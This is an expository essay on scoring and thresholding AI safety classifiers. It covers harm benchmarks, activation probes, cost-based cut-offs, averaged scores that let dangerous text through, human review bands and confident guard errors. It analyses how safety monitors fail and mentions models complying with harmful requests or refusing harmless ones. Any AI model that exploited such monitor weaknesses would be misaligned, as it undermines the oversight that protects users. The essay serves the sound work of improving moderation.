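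For the last three harms, the benchmarks disagree about which models are worse. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that concrete harms are easier to define consistently than harms that depend on context. They read the answers that divided the scorers most and found many borderline cases. For example, when a model declined to take a position on a question about race or politics but still explained the issue, some scorers counted the explanation as unsafe. The researchers also matched harms by their labels, and a label such as "hate, harassment and violence" can cover quite different prompts in different benchmarks, so they treat the whole test as exploratory.

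The people and nine language models that agreed closely on the order of hateful comments all answered the same ten questions about the same comments. Each benchmark here used its own prompts and its own definition. Agreement on an order may depend on a shared procedure, which could explain the low figure for hate.

### Harmful requests and unsafe answers

A safety score can also describe a request when the decision depends on the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, studied this problem with probes, which read a model's internal activity. One probe predicts whether a request is harmful and another predicts whether the model will refuse it. Subtracting one prediction from the other gives

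$$\Delta=P(\text{harmful request})-P(\text{refusal}).$$

A high value suggests that the model has received a harmful request and won't refuse it. Li and colleagues stress that the difference isn't a calibrated probability of unsafe behavior. A harmful request that the model will probably refuse might score 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, and a harmless one that it will probably answer might score 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The difference can also be negative, for example when a model refuses a harmless request.

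In one case from Li and colleagues, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave 0.998, while a separate probe that Li and colleagues had trained to predict unsafe answers gave 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the answer was safe. A system that used the first score to measure the model's behavior would have recorded a serious failure. Scoring answers can lead to a similar mistake. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content.

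The opposite error, giving an unsafe response, is more dangerous. A model may correctly classify a request as harmful and still comply, or it may give an unsafe answer to a harmless question, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. So even perfect detection of harmful requests would not show that a model behaves safely.

Detecting harmful requests can nevertheless look like predicting behavior. Researchers often evaluate probes by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Suppose 50 of 100 requests are harmful, and the model gives unsafe answers to ten of those and safe answers to the other 90 requests. A perfect detector of harmful requests scores the ten unsafe cases above the 50 harmless requests and level with the 40 harmful ones that got safe answers. Its AUROC for unsafe answers is

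$$\frac{50+0.5\times40}{90}\approx0.78,$$

although it has no information about which harmful requests the model will refuse. Among harmful requests alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing harmful requests and predicting unsafe answers. In a scenario that varied whether a request seemed to be part of a test, probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 for harmful requests and 0.83 for unsafe answers. The combined scores of three guard models reached 0.90 and 0.84. The probes were therefore clearly better than the guard models at recognizing harmful requests but no better at predicting unsafe answers. Their average advantage over a simple search for refusal phrases was 0.385, so a developer could make the probes look much better by choosing a weak comparison.

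Probes can predict behavior when researchers train them on answers instead of requests. In a separate study, Li and colleagues trained new probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its answer would be unsafe. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where a detector of harmful requests would fail. For three other models, the overall AUROC was between 0.889 and 0.938. In the researchers' earlier tests, the prompt numbering had given away some labels, and the same requests had appeared in both the training and test data. They corrected both flaws in this study.

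These results still depend on what the language models that labeled the answers counted as unsafe. In a scenario where users pressed a model to agree with them, two judges agreed well with each other (0.80, where 1 is perfect), but a third, Llama Guard, agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. A probe trained on Llama Guard's labels would therefore learn to predict something quite different from one trained on the others' labels. In another scenario, the length of Llama's answers alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.995, so a probe could have done well by predicting length. Li and colleagues also found that deliberate changes to a model's internal activity could reverse the probes' rankings, so high accuracy in ordinary tests doesn't show that a score is robust.

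## When one cut-off is defensible and when it misleads

A site can turn any consistent rule for allowing and blocking texts into a cut-off on a score. It gives a 1 to every text the rule blocks and a 0 to every text it allows, then sets the cut-off at 0.5. This works even for a silly rule, such as blocking every comment with an odd number of words. So a cut-off can work well on a site even if the score doesn't measure wrongness, or anything else that comes in degrees.

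The order of the scores starts to matter when someone moves the cut-off. Suppose a guard model scores harmless comments below 0.3, death threats around 0.8 and insults around 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, it blocks all the threats and insults. If the site raises the cut-off to 0.85 to be more lenient, it will publish the threats but still block the insults. Similar problems can arise when another site reuses the cut-off for different content, or when someone cites the scores to show that one kind of content is worse than another.

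*FlexGuard* tests the effect of moving the cut-off. Annotators sorted 2,000 prompts into five tiers of severity. A strict policy treats only the benign tier as safe, while a loose one treats only the two most severe tiers as unsafe. The researchers used separate examples to choose a new cut-off for each guard under each policy. The last row of the table shows what a guard would score by flagging every prompt.

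| F1 on prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

F1 tends to fall when fewer texts are unsafe, which explains part of the decline. But FlexGuard, which learned severity scores, lost about 6 points between the strict and loose policies, while Qwen3Guard lost 16. FlexGuard had an advantage, since its training scores followed the same five tiers. Still, when the researchers trained the same base model on yes-or-no labels only, it averaged 64.3 across the three policies, compared with FlexGuard's 81.8. On five public sets of prompts where the cut-off stayed fixed, FlexGuard averaged 84.0, the same as Qwen3Guard in its loose mode. Learning severity seems to have helped mainly when the cut-off changed.

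A developer who tunes a classifier on one set of prompts can also end up with the wrong setting for another. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the largest model's strict mode did better than its loose mode on the Aegis prompts, with an F1 of 91.4 against 76.0, but worse on a set from OpenAI, with 68.8 against 81.3.

### What errors cost

If a score is a probability, the costs of errors determine where the cut-off should be. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that blocking a harmless text costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and that publishing a violation costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. If a text has probability $p$ of breaking the rule, blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and allowing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is cheaper when

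$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}},\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Elkan (2001) derives the rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the same approach to Pauker and Kassirer's work on clinical decisions.

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and publishing a mild insult does 4, the cut-off for blocking insults is a probability of 1/5, or 0.20. If failing to block help with mass harm does 99 units, the cut-off for such help is 0.01. A company that used 0.20 for both would let through an answer with a 15 percent chance of helping someone commit mass murder, with an expected harm of 14.85 units, when blocking it would have an expected harm of 0.85. If it used 0.01 for both, it would block a comment with a 5 percent chance of being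 an insult, with an expected harm of 0.95 instead of 0.20. Better calibration wouldn't help, because failing to block help with mass harm would still be much worse than failing to block an insult.

The harm from an error can also vary within a category. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a card payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2 percent if it is legitimate. A bank that refuses a payment gains $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 in goodwill if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2 percent. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each record can have its own threshold for this reason. Harassment also varies widely in severity, from a passing taunt to a campaign urging someone to kill themselves.

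A company could restore a single cut-off by scoring each text by the expected loss from publishing it divided by the expected loss from blocking it, $p\,C_{\text{miss}}/\big((1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}\big)$, and blocking everything above 1. But this score depends on how likely the violation is, how many people would see it and how bad it is to silence someone, so it does not measure wrongness alone. Somebody still has to choose the ratio of $C_{\text{miss}}$ to $C_{\text{false}}$ for each category, here 4 for insults and 99 for help with mass harm. If a false alarm is equally bad in both, missing help with mass harm counts as about 25 times as bad as missing an insult. This compares unlike harms, and if some harms are incomparable, no exact ratio will be correct, though a rough one is probably good enough for insults and mass murder.

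The rule also works only if the scores are real probabilities. *Safety-Flag* corrected the scores of six language models by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62 and a score of 0.01 into 0.38. The correction leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it doesn't change any decision at that cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.01, however, a text that Llama scores just below 0.01 passes even though its corrected probability of being harmful is about 38 percent. Half the texts in *Safety-Flag* were harmful, so a site where violations are rare would need a second correction, as with Perspective's scores.

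*Safety-Flag* also calculates the cost per text of using each model:

$$R=(1-\pi)\,\text{FA}+\pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful texts, FA and Miss are the model's rates of false alarms and misses, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss when a false alarm costs 1. If 5 percent of texts are harmful and both errors cost the same, the cheapest of the six models is OLMo-2-7B, at about 0.12, although it misses 54 percent of harmful content. Publishing everything would be cheaper still, at 0.05. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, publishing everything costs 0.50, OLMo costs 0.36 and Qwen2.5-32B is cheapest at 0.22. So a company can't tell from accuracy alone whether a moderator is worth using, let alone which one to choose.

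### Scores that cancel out

An overall score often combines several kinds of harm, and how they are combined can hide a serious one. For example, a hypothetical site rates hostility and danger from 0 to 10, averages the two ratings and blocks anything that scores 5 or more.

| Text | Hostility | Danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous instructions for poisoning a reservoir | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
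| Obscene tirade against a referee | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Rude post recommending a risky stunt | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The site blocks the stunt but publishes the instructions for poisoning a reservoir, because the instructions' politeness offsets their danger in the score. Giving danger a weight of 0.8 raises the instructions' score to 7.2 but lowers the tirade's to 1.8.

Suppose the site wants to block both the instructions and the tirade, but publish a third text that scores 4.5 for each kind of harm. No choice of weights makes this possible with one cut-off. If danger has weight $w$, the instructions score $9w$ and the tirade scores $9(1-w)$. These scores add up to 9, so at least one of them is 4.5 or lower, and the cut-off must be 4.5 or lower to block both. But the third text scores 4.5 whatever the weights are, so the site would block it too.

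The site could use the higher of the two ratings instead. The instructions and the tirade would then score 9 and the milder text 4.5, so a cut-off of 5 would separate the first two from the third. The higher rating is also a single number, so the problem comes from averaging. For some policies, adding the ratings is the right choice. A post that reveals a woman's address and falsely accuses her of a crime may do both kinds of damage, so it makes sense to count both. Developers who train a classifier on overall labels never choose the weights, so they may not know which harms offset each other until they test texts like these.

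### Conditions for a single cut-off

A single cut-off is defensible if these conditions hold at least roughly:

- The site uses it to enforce one stated policy, on the kind of content that the classifier's developers had in mind.
- People who apply the policy agree on which texts are worse near the cut-off. They can disagree elsewhere. Whether torture is worse than murder doesn't affect a line between rudeness and abuse.
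- Near the cut-off, one wrongly blocked text costs about as much as another, and one wrongly published text costs about as much as another. The two costs can differ from each other, because the cost rule allows for that.
- The same score means the same thing for different groups and topics, so there is no differential functioning large enough to push texts across the line.

The first condition is easy to overlook because a guard returns a score for any text. *Safety-Flag* tested four dedicated guards on general safety benchmarks. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half the harmful items. The comparison excluded everyday moral judgments because the guards weren't designed to make them. A low score from such a guard is therefore not evidence that an act is morally acceptable.

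For the second condition, a site can use the measures from Mishra and colleagues. Raters who only separate severe from mild content can support a fixed cut-off, but a site that plans to move its cut-off needs raters whose intermediate scores are also informative.

A single cut-off seems fine for a secondhand clothes marketplace that bans sexually explicit listings, if it takes two precautions. The policy covers one kind of content, and most people would put a swimsuit photo, a nude photo and a photo of a sex act in the same order. A false alarm hides a listing for about an hour until a moderator looks at it, and a miss means that some shoppers see an explicit listing before somebody reports it. If a miss is three times as bad, the cut-off should be 0.25. The marketplace would still have to check the fourth condition, for example by testing whether listings that score 0.25 break the rule equally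 often with plus-size models and with other models. It would also need a separate rule for sexual images of children, because missing one is so much worse. The benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared ranked AI models similarly on adult content, which gives some indirect support for using a single cut-off here.

Suppose a chatbot company gives every answer one harm score and blocks anything above 0.5, whether the answer contains an insult, private information, political campaigning or advice on weapons. These topics fall under several policies, and missing a violation is far more serious under some than others. The order of answers near the cut-off is also in doubt, because the benchmarks' rankings of models hardly agreed on privacy, political campaigning or hate. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, when a user asked how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information,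 some scorers objected to any substantial explanation and others only to step-by-step instructions. They also disagreed about users who asked how "I could" get personal details by phone, because some gave weight to the stated intent and others only to how specific the answer was. No cut-off on an overall score can match all these standards. The score could still help find the worst answers, but an answer at 0.55 isn't necessarily worse than one at 0.45.

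### Separate cut-offs, vetoes and maximums

The company could set a separate cut-off for each category, such as 0.20 for insults and 0.01 for help with mass harm, and change one without affecting the other. However, the choice of category may then determine whether the company blocks a text, such as a threat against a religious group that could count as either hate or violence. False alarms also add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless texts, and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 10 percent.

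A veto blocks a text for one feature, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, so that the text's other scores can't offset it. Taken literally, a veto treats a miss as infinitely bad, so the cost rule gives a cut-off of zero, which would block every text with any chance of containing such instructions. In practice, someone has to decide how probable the instructions must be before the veto applies. Vetoes are most sensible for a few extreme harms that a detector can recognize reliably.

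The maximum-severity rule gives a text the score of its worst category. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) applies it to answers to patients' questions. Three language models rated each answer from 0 to 5 on six kinds of risky language, including instructions about treatment, doses and how urgently to seek care. "Try a saline rinse" would score 1 and "stop your insulin" would score 5. Doshi takes the maximum because severity is only ordinal, which makes a sum meaningless. But taking the maximum still only makes sense if a 4 for doses is about as bad as a 4 for treatment. That assumption is plausible here, because every scale refers to the harm a patient would suffer by following the advice. It would be much harder to justify for a scale that covers insults, fraud and privacy.

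A maximum gives the same score to an answer with one piece of moderately risky advice as to an answer with six, so Doshi also counts how many categories are present. One mistaken 5 also determines the result, which makes the maximum vulnerable to errors in the least reliable category. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.71 for doses to 0.19 for mentions of high-risk medicines, and was 0.48 for the overall score. Doshi also averages the judges' ratings, which is hard to reconcile with treating severity as ordinal.

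The study also shows that a hospital comparing models only by their overall scores could miss differences in specific risks. The six models' average risk scores were all between 1.24 and 1.43, but two of the three medical models scored lower than their general counterparts for high-risk medicines and higher for overconfident claims. The judges agreed least on these two categories, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

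Reporting the spread of ratings alongside the average would reveal polarized cases, but it requires several ratings of each text, and the site still has to decide whether to publish the text. The spread is most useful for deciding which texts a person should review.

### Sending the middle to a person

Many systems block high scores, allow low ones and send the rest to moderators. The cost rule extends to this arrangement. If a review costs $r$ and the moderator is always right, review is the cheapest option when

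$$\frac{r}{C_{\text{miss}}}<p<1-\frac{r}{C_{\text{false}}}.$$

If a false alarm has a weight of 1, a missed insult 4 and a human review 0.2, moderators should review possible insults that the classifier scores between 0.05 and 0.80. For help with mass harm, review should start at a score of 0.002. If the weight of a review is 0.8 or more, the site should stop sending insults to review and return to a single cut-off of 0.20 for them.

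Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a more selective method. They trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong, using signals such as its confidence, and sent the decisions it flagged to people for review. GPT-4o-mini made 150 errors in about 900 test decisions. They report that the method reduced costs from $127 without review to $38, while the best simpler method they tried cost $132.

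The saving is much smaller than it looks because Bachar and colleagues' formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, first by leaving the loss out of the total for missed errors and then by subtracting it as a credit. Elkan warns about this kind of mistake, which comes from measuring costs against different baselines. Their figures imply that people reviewed 148 decisions and caught about 100 errors, at about $0.54 per review and $0.85 per missed error. The total cost is then 148 × 0.54 + 50 × 0.85, or about $122, which is hardly less than the cost of no review. The best simpler method would have cost about $219, because it sent 331 decisions to people and caught only a few more errors. Reviews were expensive in this example. At five cents each, the new method would have cost about $50.

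Bachar and colleagues also had the language models state why a case was unclear. If evidence is missing, such as the transcript of a video, a senior moderator can investigate. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the company needs to change the policy. A stated reason is more useful than a score of 0.5, which doesn't distinguish these two problems. They acknowledge that their fixed penalties for errors are unrealistic, since some errors are more serious than others.

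A middle band can't catch errors that a model makes confidently. In *Safety-Flag*, sending the least confident half of decisions to people reduced Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest from 17 to 8 percent, but OLMo's was still 25 percent. *Safety Reconstructed* finds that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards it tested, makes many more errors with over 90 percent confidence than the paper's own model does. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which applies the cost rule to computer security alerts, recommends escalating uncertain alerts that fall just below the cut-off. This would also miss confident mistakes, which would be well below the cut-off.

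### The case for one number

These alternatives all add decisions that somebody has to make and defend. With a single published cut-off, a site treats texts with the same score alike, whoever wrote them, and a user who appeals can learn exactly how far a post's score was over the cut-off. An auditor can rerun the classifier and count the errors. If a company has ten cut-offs, three vetoes and a review band, outsiders will find it harder to notice when it relaxes one of them to please an advertiser. But an audit of a single cut-off should break the errors down by category and group, because the scores may be biased, and treating equal scores alike would then be unfair.

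A single cut-off also needs less data. Suppose a site has 400 labeled examples, half of them harmful, and its classifier misses 20 percent of the harmful ones. The site can estimate that rate to within about 5 or 6 percentage points. If it divides the same examples evenly among ten categories, the margin of error for each category is about 18 points, and it would mostly be tuning its ten cut-offs to noise. Small sites may therefore do better with one cut-off and one or two vetoes, even if the categories differ.

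Speed is another argument for simple systems. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the label-only guard took about 1/150 as long as the reasoning guard. It was slightly better at detecting harmful answers (an F1 of 77.3 compared with 76.6) and somewhat worse at detecting harmful requests (75.9 compared with 78.7). The written reasoning seems to have had little influence on the slower guard's verdicts, since regenerating it changed only 2.5 percent of them for text and 7.8 percent for images. The fast guard can check a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stop it once the score crosses the cut-off. A harmless answer of 20 sentences then has 20 chances to cross it, so a cut-off chosen for complete answers may stop too many harmless ones.

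Speed is a reason to avoid long reasoning, but a fast model can still return more than one score. OpenAI's moderation service returns 13 scores for each request. A company can compute scores for insults, privacy and weapons in the same step and apply a different cut-off to each with almost no delay. It has to do the extra work beforehand, by collecting labels for every category and deciding how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss.
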